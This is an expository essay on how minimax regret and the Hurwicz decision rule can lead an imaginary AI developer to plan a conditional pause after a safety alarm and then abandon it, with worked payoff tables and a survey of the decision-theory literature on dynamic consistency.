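# Dynamic inconsistency of minimax regret and Hurwicz rules in staged decisions about AI development

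## Rules for choosing without probabilities, and choices made in stages

Dynamic inconsistency occurs when a chooser's later choice conflicts with their earlier plan, even though their aims have not changed and nothing unforeseen has happened. Suppose an AI developer uses a fixed decision rule to choose a plan to keep building more capable systems but pause if a safety test gives an alarming result. Some months later, a test gives such a result. The developer applies the same rule to its current situation, and the rule now favours continuing to build, even though the plan had allowed for exactly this result.

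Minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule, two rules for choosing without probabilities, can both lead to this reversal. The developer is imaginary, and no published account shows an AI company choosing by either rule. But several companies have at some point promised to pause under stated conditions. People usually turn to such rules because there are no agreed odds for the outcomes, and that is about as true of advanced AI as of anything. Some decision theorists take the reversal as proof that the rules are bad. Others want the chooser to foresee it or to carry out the plan anyway, and still others rebuild the rules so that it cannot happen.

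### Three rules applied to one table

A *state* is one complete way the uncertain facts could turn out. Each option open to the chooser has a payoff in each state, a number for how good the result would be. When the choosing takes place over time, the options are *plans*: full lists of what to do at every stage, whatever the chooser learns on the way. The *menu* is the set of options against which the chooser measures regret. *Regret* in a state is the best payoff that anything on the menu would have given there, minus the payoff the chooser actually got. Writing $u(f,s)$ for the payoff of option $f$ in state $s$, and $M$ for the menu, Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, define it as

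$$r_M(f,s)=\max_{g\in M}u(g,s)-u(f,s).$$

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret over all states, $\max_s r_M(f,s)$, is smallest. Maximin is simpler: it picks the option with the best worst payoff, the highest $\min_s u(f,s)$. The Hurwicz rule scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs,

$$H_a(f)=a\max_s u(f,s)+(1-a)\min_s u(f,s),$$

where $a$, the optimism index, lies between 0 and 1. With $a=0$ the rule is just maximin. Some writers put the index on the worst payoff and call it a pessimism index, so that their 0.3 is 0.7 here.

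The payoffs below are invented. A developer can go ahead at full speed (Go), go ahead slowly with more testing (Slow) or abandon the project (Stop). The system it would build is either safe or dangerous.

| Option | Safe | Dangerous | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Hurwicz score, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Slow | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stop | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

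Maximin picks Stop because its worst payoff is 4, compared with 0 for Go and 1 for Slow. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best payoff in each state, which is 10 if the system is safe and 4 if it is dangerous. The regrets are 0 and 4 for Go, 2 and 3 for Slow, and 6 and 0 for Stop, so minimax regret picks Slow, which has the smallest maximum. The Hurwicz rule picks Go with an index of 0.5 and Stop with any index below 0.4, but no index makes it pick Slow.

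Such disagreement is common. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, applies five rules to one table of stock-market payoffs and gets four different choices.

Under minimax regret, unlike the other two rules, an option that the chooser rejects can still change which of the others the rule selects. Removing Stop from the menu lowers the best payoff in the dangerous state from 4 to 1. The largest regret then drops to 1 for Go and 2 for Slow, so the rule switches from Slow to Go. Denœux shows the same effect by adding a sixth stock to his table. The rule does not select the new stock, but it switches from one of the original stocks to another. He considers this a good argument against minimax regret as a standard of rational choice.

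The Hurwicz rule ignores everything between the best payoff and the worst. Across three states, an option with payoffs of 0, 5 and 10 gets the same score at every index as one with payoffs of 0, 9 and 10, though the second is never worse and is better in one state. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that Leonid Hurwicz started from four axioms that each look harmless and showed that any preferences obeying them can depend only on best and worst cases. If one axiom is strengthened slightly, so that the chooser must prefer an option that is never worse and is better in some state, the axioms contradict each other.

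Standard minimax regret assumes that the chooser eventually learns the true state, but a developer that stops may never find out whether its system would have been safe. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, counts regret only where the chooser ends up knowing that some other act would have done better. In his worked example, the standard rule rejects one act because its largest regret is 20. If the chooser learns only her payoff, however, she cannot distinguish the state that produces this regret from one in which the act was the best available. The act's largest regret then falls to 5, and Bonanno's rule chooses it.

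### Where the rules come from and why anyone uses them

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) to correct maximin's excessive caution. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (Pittarelli, 2013) gives an example of the kind Savage had in mind, in which maximin chooses an act that can yield at most 0.1 units of payoff more than its rival but as much as 944 units less.

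The economist Hurwicz proposed his rule in February 1951 in a discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research group. He was interested in situations where the evidence is too thin to support any probabilities. The mathematician John Milnor then compared the competing rules by the axioms they satisfy, first in a 1951 RAND Corporation memorandum, *Games Against Nature*, and then in a 1954 chapter with the same title, which later writers usually cite.

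The main alternative to these rules is expected utility, which multiplies the payoff in each state by that state's probability and adds up the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, it is the standard approach in economics and policy analysis, even for catastrophic risks. But it needs probabilities, and the people best placed to estimate them for advanced AI disagree widely.

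They also disagree about where the danger lies. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, gives the case against haste, which is that safety work takes time, and humanity could be destroyed if developers do not have enough time at each stage to make sure the next systems are safe. But a pause by one careful developer may leave the lead to a careless one, and a long general pause would hold back whatever medical and scientific advances the systems could have delivered. Advice to be cautious is not much help when it is unclear which option is the cautious one. Maximin is not much help either, because it ranks the options only by how bad their worst outcomes are. Minimax regret at least takes account of what would be lost by choosing each option if the opposite fear proved right, and the Hurwicz rule gives some weight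 to success.

### Checkpoints and consistency

The developer chooses once in the table but at least twice in the pause story, and it learns something between choices. A decision tree shows the order of these choices and events. Some forks are the chooser's decisions, such as whether to build or stop, or whether to pause or go on. Others are events the chooser doesn't control, such as whether a test gives an alarming result. A *checkpoint* is a point at which the chooser learns something and can act on it. In Halpern and Leung's version, nature fixes the true state at the start and the chooser learns about it gradually, so the set of possible states can shrink but never grow. Options also disappear. Once a developer has built a system, it can no longer choose never to build it, and that choice becomes a *forgone option*.

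The idea that people might not follow their own best plans entered economics through the study of changing tastes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who chooses the best spending plan today will stick to it when free to reconsider, and found that in general they will not. His model leaves out risk. The inconsistency comes from discounting, which means giving a pleasure less weight the further off it is. As the dates draw nearer, their relative weights change unless the person discounts at a constant rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives the familiar example of a person who always means to save for retirement but, at each opportunity, prefers one more small indulgence. The developer, by contrast, values every outcome after the alarm exactly as it did before, and only the remaining states and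 options are different.

A rule is *dynamically consistent* if a plan it judges best at the start is still best, by the same rule, at each later stage the plan reaches. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) gives an example of a violation in which a drug regulator publishes its criteria for approving new drugs, receives trial data that meet all of them, and then rejects the drug.

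Their formal definition pairs a criterion for the start with a criterion for after the data arrive, and the second can be hard to supply. Under expected utility, the chooser updates the probabilities and maximises again. Minimax regret has no probabilities to update. If the test result could have occurred in every state, because safe systems sometimes set off the alarm too, it excludes no states, and Lim and Park point out that a chooser who admits every possible set of odds learns nothing from it. The rule can therefore respond to a test in this setting only if the test rules out states. The chooser can then drop those states and apply the rule to the rest.

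Applying the rule afresh relies on a principle that decision theorists call *consequentialism*, which is distinct from the moral theory of that name. Under this principle, a later choice depends only on what can still happen, not on lost options or events that failed to occur. With minimax regret, this can change the developer's choice. If Stop is no longer open at a second stage, a consequentialist deletes it from the menu and so switches from Slow to Go, despite having learned nothing about the system. Halpern and Leung observe that most earlier work on regret over time deleted forgone options in this way, typically without comment. People often do consider forgone options, as when someone weighing job offers compares them with what a different career would have brought.

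### Why expected utility never reverses

An expected utility maximiser who reaches a checkpoint updates by Bayes' rule: discard the excluded states, and divide the probability of each survivor by the total probability of the survivors. Now take two plans, $f$ and $g$, that differ only in what they prescribe after an alarm, and let $E$ be the set of states in which the alarm sounds. In all other states the two plans pay the same, so those terms cancel:

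$$EU(f)-EU(g)=\sum_{s\in E}p(s)\,[u(f,s)-u(g,s)]=P(E)\,[EU(f\mid E)-EU(g\mid E)].$$

The gap between the plans at the start equals the gap after the alarm multiplied by the probability of an alarm. As long as that probability is above zero, the two gaps have the same sign, so a pause that looked better in advance still looks better when the alarm comes.

Suppose the alarm has a probability of 0.2 and both plans yield 10 if it stays silent. After an alarm, pausing is worth 4 on average and going on is worth 1. At the start, the plan to pause is worth 8.8 and the plan to go on regardless is worth 8.2. If both plans instead yield 1,000 when the alarm stays silent, the values become 800.8 and 800.2, so the difference is still 0.6.

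Minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule rank options by extreme values rather than by a sum over states. An extreme may lie on the branch that the alarm closes off. If it does, another payoff becomes the best case, or another regret the largest, and the order of the remaining options can change.

The cancelling step assumes what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls separability, which means that what an outcome in one state adds to the value of an option does not depend on what the option would have paid in other states. Many people's choices violate it. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, 100 tickets decide the prize. People tend to prefer a certain \$2,400 to a gamble that pays \$2,500 on 33 tickets, \$2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. But if the 66 tickets are changed to pay nothing under either option, many people prefer 33 chances of \$2,500 to 34 chances of \$2,400. An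 expected utility maximiser would not switch, because the change is the same for both options. One explanation is regret, since winning nothing feels worse when one could have had \$2,400 for certain.

If a chooser has expected utility preferences at every stage, dynamic consistency and consequentialism both hold exactly when the chooser updates by Bayes' rule. *Conservative Updating* (2021) credits this result to Paolo Ghirardato. A theorem in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that choosers who seem to update in some other way are dynamically consistent exactly when their behaviour can be explained as Bayesian updating, perhaps with mistaken beliefs about how the signals arise.

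Halpern and Leung cite a 1993 proof by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton that, under minimal assumptions, only expected utility maximisers avoid reversals. For choosers whose preferences respond to not knowing the odds, *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) states that no method of updating preserves both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. There is an exception for sets of probabilities with a special structure.

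### Conditional pause commitments

A *conditional pause commitment* is a promise to stop or delay AI development or deployment if a stated condition, the *trigger*, is met. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs the time. Its main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious user a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer should not deploy or even store such a model until it can reliably prevent users from getting this help and prevent theft of the model. In practice this probably means pausing when warning signs appear, before the model has the full capability.

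As a decision tree, the commitment is a plan to build, test, and then pause or continue depending on the result. Much like rules that do without probabilities, it appeals to people because they don't have to settle how likely the dangerous capability is first. People who expect the capability soon can sign up because they expect real safeguards to follow, and people who expect it late or never can sign up because they think they are agreeing to little more than some tests.

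However, the Carnegie Endowment warns that a model that seems to have the dangerous capability in tests may only have memorised similar tasks, and that a model that seems to lack it may show it if prompted differently or given better tools. So a developer whose tests have just raised an alarm still does not know whether its system is dangerous. It has ruled out some of the states it started with and faces a new choice under those that remain, so if it decides by minimax regret or the Hurwicz rule, it has to apply the rule again.

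## How minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule abandon a planned pause

Removing Stop was enough to change the minimax regret choice from Slow to Go. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, uses an example with three options and two states to show how the same effect can make a decision maker abandon a plan.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret with all three on the menu | Largest regret without *h* |
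|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| *g* | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| *h* | −1 | 5 | 5 | |

With all three options on the menu, the best payoffs are 4 in the first state and 5 in the second. Option *f* falls short of these by 2 and 3, so its largest regret is 3, the smallest of the three options, and the rule picks it. When *h* leaves the menu, the best payoff in the second state drops from 5 to 2. In that state, *f*'s regret falls to 0 and *g*'s falls from 4 to 1. The largest regret is now 2 for *f* and 1 for *g*, so the rule picks *g*.

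Hayashi puts the two choices in sequence to answer the objection that choosing among three options and choosing between two are different problems, so different answers are no fault. At the first stage, the chooser either takes *h* or keeps *f* and *g* open. At the second stage, having learned nothing new, a chooser who kept them open picks one. Someone who wants *f* at the first stage will turn down *h* to get it, but once *h* is gone will take *g* instead.

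Hayashi tests consistency by asking the chooser at each stage which plan they would pick if their choice were final. Here the chooser picks *f* at the first stage and *g* at the second. The question has to be hypothetical because a chooser who could make a final choice at the first stage would have nothing left to decide at the second.

Halpern and Leung (2018) give a similar example in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. A diner is allergic to either MSG or basil and doesn't know which. All the food at the Italian restaurant contains basil. The Chinese restaurant serves a stir-fry, which contains MSG, and plain rice, which doesn't but which the diner does not enjoy. Minimax regret picks the Chinese restaurant and the rice, a plan whose largest regret is 5. Once the diner is at the Chinese restaurant, the Italian restaurant is no longer an option, and regret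 is measured only against the dishes that remain. The stir-fry now has a largest regret of 2 and the rice 3, so the diner orders the stir-fry despite having learned nothing new about the allergy.

### The investor who plans to sell on bad news

In Hayashi's second example, an investor who holds a stock also receives news. The investor can sell now, sell after the first piece of news, or wait until the end. Good news raises the price by 5 and bad news lowers it by 7. After good news the price then rises by 14 or falls by 4, and after bad news it rises by 11 or falls by 9. Selling now has a payoff of 0. The investor has five possible plans.

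| Plan | Good news, then up | Good news, then down | Bad news, then up | Bad news, then down | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold whatever the news | 19 | 1 | 4 | −16 | 16 |
| Hold on good news, sell on bad | 19 | 1 | −7 | −7 | 11 |
| Sell on good news, hold on bad | 5 | 5 | 4 | −16 | 16 |
| Wait for the news, then sell | 5 | 5 | −7 | −7 | 14 |
| Sell at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

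Minimax regret picks the second plan, the ordinary prudent one of holding the stock and selling if the news is bad. After bad news, holding pays 4 if the price recovers and −16 if it falls further, while selling pays −7 either way. The largest regret from holding is 9, if the price falls further, and the largest regret from selling is 11, if it recovers. Minimax regret now favors holding, so the investor doesn't sell as planned.

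Hayashi rules out the usual explanations for a broken plan. The investor's tastes stay the same, and they remember everything, read the news correctly and do not discount the future. The remaining explanation is consequentialism, which leads the investor to ignore both the two states that the news excluded and the lost chance to sell at the start. Hayashi also proves that the conflict is general for consequentialists whose choices depend on the menu, so it is not specific to these prices.

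### The pause example

Some economic models of how fast AI should advance already use minimax regret. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a regulator who fixes how a laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, before anyone knows how well safety research works. Across 13 possibilities for how well it works, the regulator picks the fixed division that minimizes the largest excess risk of catastrophe, compared with what a fully informed regulator would have achieved. The regulator chooses only once, with no rule for revising the division as facts come in, so the model does not cover the inconsistency that can arise when the same regulator has to choose again.

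Suppose a developer can stop now or build a system and test it. If it builds, it can later pause or scale, meaning go on to larger and more capable systems. There are three possible states, in which the tests give reassuring evidence, raise a false alarm, or raise an alarm about a real danger. After testing, the developer knows whether there is an alarm, but if there is one, it doesn't know whether the danger is real.

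The payoffs are invented. They match the investor's table, except that the two good-news states are merged into one worth 20. Pausing loses 7 whether or not the danger is real, as it might if the developer had spent its money and rivals were catching up.

| Plan | Reassuring evidence | False alarm | Alarm with real danger | Largest regret | Hurwicz score, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
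| Build and always scale | 20 | 4 | −16 | 16 | 2 |
| Build and pause on alarm | 20 | −7 | −7 | 11 | 6.5 |

The third plan resembles a conditional pause commitment, and both rules pick it. Minimax regret compares each plan's payoffs with the best available, which are 20 if the evidence is reassuring, 4 in a false alarm and 0 if the danger is real. It then picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret. Stopping has a maximum regret of 20, when the evidence would have been reassuring. Always scaling has a maximum of 16, when the danger is real, and the plan to pause has a maximum of 11, in a false alarm. The plan to pause also has the highest Hurwicz score of the three, 6.5, which is midway between its best payoff of 20 and its worst of −7.

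*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports a near consensus that a chooser should discard any option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. This less contentious principle does not settle the choice here, because each of the three plans does better than each of the others in at least one state. It eliminates no options after the alarm either.

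Now the developer builds, and the alarm sounds. The developer can no longer choose to stop at the start, and it knows that it is not in the first state.

| Choice after the alarm | False alarm | Real danger | Largest regret | Hurwicz score, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 4 | −16 | 9 | −6 |
| Pause | −7 | −7 | 11 | −7 |

Both rules now pick scaling. A developer that follows either rule at each stage therefore builds and always scales, a plan both rules ranked second at the start. The payoffs after the alarm are all as the developer expected.

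### What each rule responds to

Both rules abandon the planned pause, but for different reasons. Between the start and the alarm, the developer loses the option to stop and rules out the state with reassuring evidence. The table shows the effect of each change separately and then of both together. In its second row, the developer can no longer choose to stop but still measures its regret against stopping.

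| Stopping at the start | Reassuring state | Largest regret, scale and pause | Minimax regret picks | Hurwicz score, scale and pause | Hurwicz rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the menu | Still possible | 16 and 11 | Pause | 2 and 6.5 | Pause |
| On the menu | Excluded | 16 and 11 | Pause | −6 and −7 | Scale |
| Off the menu | Still possible | 9 and 11 | Scale | 2 and 6.5 | Pause |
| Off the menu | Excluded | 9 and 11 | Scale | −6 and −7 | Scale |

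The minimax regret choice switches from pausing to scaling once stopping is no longer available. If the danger is real, stopping at the start would have yielded 0, so scaling has a regret of 16. Without that option, the best payoff in that state is the −7 from pausing, and the regret of scaling falls to 9. The largest regret of pausing occurs if the alarm is false, when the best payoff is the 4 from scaling. That regret doesn't change, because scaling is still available. The original preference for pausing therefore depended on a comparison with stopping, which the developer had ranked last and was never going to choose.

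The news does not contribute to this. Both building plans have zero regret in the reassuring state, so excluding that state does not change their largest regrets.

The Hurwicz rule switches from pausing to scaling because the alarm rules out the state in which both building plans pay 20. Losing the option to stop doesn't affect how the two plans compare, since the rule scores each option only by its own payoffs. At the start, both plans have a best payoff of 20, so the rule favors pausing, whose worst payoff is −7 against −16 for scaling. After the alarm, scaling's best payoff is 4, which is 11 better than pausing's, and its worst is 9 worse. With equal weights on the best and worst payoffs, the rule now favors scaling.

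Fargier and Guillaume (2018), in *Sequential decision making under uncertainty*, trace the Hurwicz rule's failure to its lack of a property they call weak monotonicity. Under a rule with this property, a gamble that is at least as good as another remains so after the same outcomes are added to both. In the pause example, when only the outcomes that follow an alarm are counted, scaling scores −6 and pausing scores −7, so the rule prefers scaling. Adding a possible payoff of 20 to both options changes the scores to 2 for scaling and 6.5 for pausing, so the rule prefers pausing.

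*Deciding under ignorance* (Dubois, Fargier and colleagues, 2015) gives a harsher case than the pause example. A chooser who enters a gamble will face one of two decisions, determined by chance. In the first decision, the cautious choice yields 10 or 20 and the bold one 2 or 25. In the second, the cautious choice yields 1 or 19 and the bold one 0 or 24. For any Hurwicz index strictly between 0 and 1, the best plan at the start is to be bold in the first decision and cautious in the second, because its best payoff is 25, its worst is 1, and no other plan matches both.

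But the 25 comes from one decision and the 1 from the other. The difference between a worst payoff of 2 and one of 10 did not affect the plan's score, but it matters when the first decision arrives, and a chooser with an optimism index below 8/13 (about 0.62) then switches to caution. When the second arrives, anyone with an index above 1/6 (about 0.17) switches to boldness. Every chooser with an index between 0 and 1 therefore abandons the plan in at least one of the two decisions, and those with an index between the two thresholds abandon it in both. Fargier and Guillaume use the same tree, with its payoffs scaled down, as their counterexample.

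The reversal also occurs under a version of the Hurwicz rule that uses a range of probabilities. The chooser works out the expected payoff under the least and the most favourable probabilities in the range, then takes a weighted average of the two. *Dynamically Consistent α-Maxmin Expected Utility* (Beissner, Lin and Riedel, 2017) gives an example with equal weights. A price moves twice, and each time the chance of an upward move is between a quarter and three quarters. Asset X pays 8 or 0 if the first move is up and 4 or 0 if it is down. Asset Y pays 4.1 if the first move is up and 2.2 if it is down.

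At the start, X is worth 3.25 and Y is worth 3.15. After a move up, X is worth 4 and Y is worth 4.1. After a move down, X is worth 2 and Y is worth 2.2. So the chooser prefers X today but knows they will prefer Y tomorrow whatever happens. This happens even though the set of probabilities in the example is rectangular, a property that is enough to keep a chooser consistent if they look only at the worst case.

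### Why maximin does not reverse in this way

Maximin is also sensitive to extremes, but it carries out its planned pause in a modified version of the pause example. In the original example, it stops at the start because the worst payoff from stopping is 0. If stopping instead pays −10 in every state, maximin builds and plans to pause, since the worst payoff is −7 with a pause, −10 with stopping, and −16 with scaling. After the alarm, the worst payoffs from pausing and scaling are still −7 and −16, so it pauses.

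This holds for any payoffs. Take two plans that differ only in what they prescribe after an alarm. Let $m$ be the worst payoff either of them can yield if there is no alarm, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be their worst payoffs if there is one. At the start, maximin compares

$$\min(m,w_1)\quad\text{with}\quad\min(m,w_2).$$

If the first plan is better after the alarm, then $w_1 > w_2$, so $\min(m,w_1) \ge \min(m,w_2)$. Maximin therefore never strictly prefers one plan at the start and the other after the alarm.

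A maximin developer can be indifferent at the start, though. If some state without an alarm paid −20 under both building plans, their worst payoffs would tie at −20, and the developer might break the tie by planning to scale. After the alarm, it would strictly prefer to pause. Fargier and Guillaume state that under maximin there is always at least one best plan whose later parts are still best when they are reached, but that not every best plan has this property. They say the same of the rule that ranks plans only by their best payoff. The Hurwicz rule blends these two rules but does not guarantee that such a plan exists.

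The argument also explains the second row of the table of causes. With a fixed menu, every plan has a fixed regret in every state, and minimax regret is maximin applied to those regrets with their signs reversed, so excluding states cannot produce a strict reversal. But if a chooser has a set of probability distributions over the states and minimises the largest expected regret, news can reverse the ranking even when every forgone option stays on the menu, as Halpern and Leung point out in their 2015 paper.

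### How much depends on the numbers

Suppose pausing after an alarm pays $-x$ in both alarm states and the rest of the table is unchanged. Minimax regret plans to pause and then abandons the plan when $x$ is between 6 and 12. At the start, the largest regret is $4+x$ for the plan to pause and 16 for always scaling, so the rule plans to pause if $x$ is below 12. After the alarm, the largest regrets are $4+x$ for pausing and $16-x$ for scaling, so the rule pauses only if $x$ is below 6.

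With an index of 0.5, the Hurwicz scores at the start are $(20-x)/2$ for the plan to pause and 2 for always scaling, so the first threshold is 16. The second threshold is again 6.

| Loss from pausing after an alarm | Minimax regret | Hurwicz rule, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | Plans to pause, and pauses | Plans to pause, and pauses |
| Between 6 and 12 | Plans to pause, then scales | Plans to pause, then scales |
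| Between 12 and 16 | Plans to scale, and scales | Plans to pause, then scales |
| Above 16 | Plans to scale, and scales | Plans to scale, and scales |

Both rules reverse the plan to pause when pausing causes a moderate loss, but not when the loss is small. A moderate loss is roughly where a developer would feel real pressure to reconsider.

The reversal also depends on the index. With $x$ back at 7, a developer using the Hurwicz rule builds only if the index is above 7/27, or about 0.26, and below that stops at the start. After the alarm, scaling scores $20a-16$ and pausing scores −7, so the developer scales if the index is above 0.45. With an index between 0.26 and 0.45, the developer builds and then pauses after the alarm as planned. With an index above 0.45 and below 1, the developer plans to pause but scales after the alarm. With an index of 1, only the best payoff counts, so the two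 building plans tie at the start, and the developer scales after the alarm.

The reversal also depends on how bad the real danger is, and −16 is a mild payoff for some of the outcomes that people fear from advanced AI. If scaling into real danger had a payoff of −1,000, a developer using either rule would plan to pause and then do so, at least with a Hurwicz index of 0.5. When pausing has a payoff of −7, minimax regret reverses only if the payoff of scaling into real danger is between −11 and −18, and the Hurwicz rule with an index of 0.5 reverses only if it is between −7 and −18. A developer that fully counts a catastrophe in its payoffs may therefore be safe from the reversal. But a higher index shifts the range to much worse payoffs. At 0.9, the Hurwicz rule still favors scaling after the alarm when the payoff of scaling into real danger is −100.

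An expected utility maximiser gives a useful point of comparison. Write $q$ for the probability that the danger is real, given an alarm. Scaling after the alarm is then worth $4(1-q)-16q$, or $4-20q$, and pausing is worth −7, so pausing is better when $q$ exceeds 0.55. The same threshold applies at the start, as it must for a rule that never reverses. (Building with the intention to pause beats stopping if the chance of reassuring evidence is above 7/27.)

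That comparison also lets us express the size of the reversal in terms of $q$. For a general loss $x$, a developer maximizing expected utility pauses when $x$ is below $20q-4$. Under minimax regret, the threshold is 12 at the start and 6 after the alarm, which match expected utility with $q$ equal to 0.8 and 0.5. Under the Hurwicz rule with an index of 0.5, the equivalent $q$ drops from 1 to 0.5. A developer using either rule thus plans as though an alarm would be strong evidence of danger, then acts after one as though the chances were even, despite having learned nothing about false alarms in the meantime.

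### Choosing by lottery

Savage's rule is often applied to randomised choices, so we can check whether the reversal depends on making the developer pick a single plan. If a lottery chooses the plan, the developer's regret in each state is the average over the lottery's results, and mixing plans lowers the largest of these averages. In the pause example, the best lottery at the start gives about a 33 per cent chance to stopping, 20 per cent to always scaling and 47 per cent to pausing on alarm. Its average regret is about 6.5 in every state, compared with a largest regret of 11 for the best single plan.

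If the lottery selects building, the planned chance of scaling after an alarm is 0.20 divided by 0.67, or about 0.30. If the alarm then sounds and the developer applies the rule again to its two remaining choices, a chance $c$ of scaling gives an average regret of $11(1-c)$ in a false alarm and $9c$ in real danger. The rule picks $c=0.55$, where both are 4.95. Keeping the planned 0.30 would leave a largest average regret of about 7.7. The developer therefore nearly doubles its chance of scaling, which reverses the plan only in part.

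A result in Lim and Park shows why this is odd. When the chooser can randomise, a minimax regret choice also maximises expected utility under some set of odds. Statisticians call these odds least favourable because an opponent would pick them to make the chooser's regret as large as possible. In the pause example they are 7/27 for reassuring evidence, 9/27 for a false alarm and 11/27 for real danger. After updating on the alarm, the probability of real danger is 11/20, or 0.55.

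At these odds, scaling and pausing have equal expected utility, so the planned chance of 0.30 is as good as 0.55 or any other. The least favourable odds for the new two-option problem also put real danger at 0.55. The lottery changes even though the odds do not, because minimax regret balances the regrets in the different states, and the regret from scaling into real danger has fallen from 16 to 9.

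Lim and Park warn that the chooser need not believe such odds. Still, the switch can be explained without any change of opinion about the danger. Under the Hurwicz rule with an index of 0.5, allowing lotteries does not even soften the reversal if each lottery is judged by its average payoff in each state. The best lottery at the start puts probability 1 on the plan to pause, and the best one after the alarm puts probability 1 on scaling.

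## The view that the reversal discredits the rules

A developer that plans to pause and then scales is not obviously irrational, since people often drop plans for good reasons. Critics who think the reversal discredits minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule therefore have to show what is wrong with reversing. Some argue that a developer that follows either rule will take a loss by paying for an option and then not using it. Others cite theorems according to which a chooser who never reverses in any decision tree must be maximising expected utility.

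### Paying for a pause and not using it

Suppose the developer in the pause example can pause after an alarm only if it prepares in advance, say by negotiating contracts that allow a delay. The preparation costs 1 whatever happens. The developer now has four plans.

| Plan | Reassuring evidence | False alarm | Alarm with real danger | Largest regret | Hurwicz score, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
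| Stop now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Build without paying, and scale | 20 | 4 | −16 | 16 | 2 |
| Pay, build and pause on alarm | 19 | −8 | −8 | 12 | 5.5 |
| Pay, build and scale anyway | 19 | 3 | −17 | 17 | 1 |

Both rules pick the plan to pay and pause, so the developer pays the fee and builds. When the alarm sounds, scaling yields 3 or −17 and pausing yields −8. The largest regret is 9 for scaling and 11 for pausing, and the Hurwicz scores are −7 and −8, so under both rules the developer now scales. It ends up with the payoffs in the last row of the table, which are 1 lower in every state than those from building without paying.

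The developer cannot blame bad luck, since the fee did it no good in any state. A developer using minimax regret would pay not just 1 but any fee below 5, and one using the Hurwicz rule would pay any fee below 4.5. Both would still scale after the alarm.

An expected utility maximiser never wastes the fee like this. It pays only if, at the start, it values the planned pause at more than the fee, and because its preferences do not reverse, it still prefers to pause when the alarm comes.

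Philosophers use arguments of this form to defend the axioms of expected utility directly, as in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*. A better-known related argument is the money pump, in which someone exploits a chooser's inconsistency by offering them a series of trades that leaves them poorer. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, doubts that money pumps matter much, because most people are inconsistent themselves and might not want to exploit others for it, competition would drive exploiters' profits towards zero, and victims would notice before they were ruined.

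The first two of these doubts do not help the developer, because nobody is exploiting it, and the fee may be the real cost of preparing for a pause. The third has some force, since the loss happens once and stays below 5. But the critic's objection does not depend on a large loss. It is that the developer chose a course that was worse, by its own payoffs, than another in every state.

A better reply is that the developer pays only because it wrongly expects to pause. If it predicted that it would scale after the alarm, it would compare (19, 3, −17) with (20, 4, −16) and keep its money. So the sure loss affects only a naive chooser, one who picks the best-looking plan at each stage without foreseeing later reversals. I think this reply is correct, since the example shows only that using either rule without foresight is a mistake. But foresight does not remove the reversal. The developer still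 cannot have the plan that its rule ranks first, and Etchart-Vincent objects that choosers who plan around their own reversals can still end up with a second-best plan or pay to commit themselves to a better one.

### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond made a case against such rules that does not depend on a fee. Etchart-Vincent retells an example from his 1976 work on changing tastes, in which a potential addict can refuse to drink but cannot stop after starting. The best plan is to drink for a while and then stop, but someone who adopts it without foresight becomes an addict, the outcome they most wanted to avoid.

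The addict's tastes change, but Hayashi describes a more general result that Hammond proved for choices without uncertainty. As in Hayashi's own example with *f*, *g* and *h*, the chooser turns down one option to keep another open, then no longer wants the one kept open. Hayashi notes that the statistician Herman Chernoff had already used this argument to criticise rules that depend on the menu.

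Hammond gives his fuller argument in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). The philosopher Isaac Levi explains that Hammond hoped to resolve much of the controversy about rational choice by working out what follows from an "almost unquestioned" idea, that people should value acts by their consequences.

Hammond considers how a chooser would behave in every possible decision tree and imposes two requirements. The first, *consistency*, is that from any point in a tree, the chooser acts as they would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. This includes the principle that the earlier sections called consequentialism, since lost options and excluded states are no longer part of the problem. The second requirement, which Hammond calls consequentialism in a different sense, is that if two trees offer the same set of payoffs in each state, the chooser must end up with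 the same ones from both, whatever the shapes of the trees.

The pause example shows how the independence principle follows. In one decision tree, the developer commits before the test to either pausing or scaling if the alarm sounds. In another, it waits for the result and chooses only if the alarm sounds. Both trees offer the same payoffs, so the developer must make the same choice in both. When it waits, consistency requires it to choose after the alarm as if silence had never been possible. Its choice before the test therefore cannot depend on what it would get if the alarm stayed silent.

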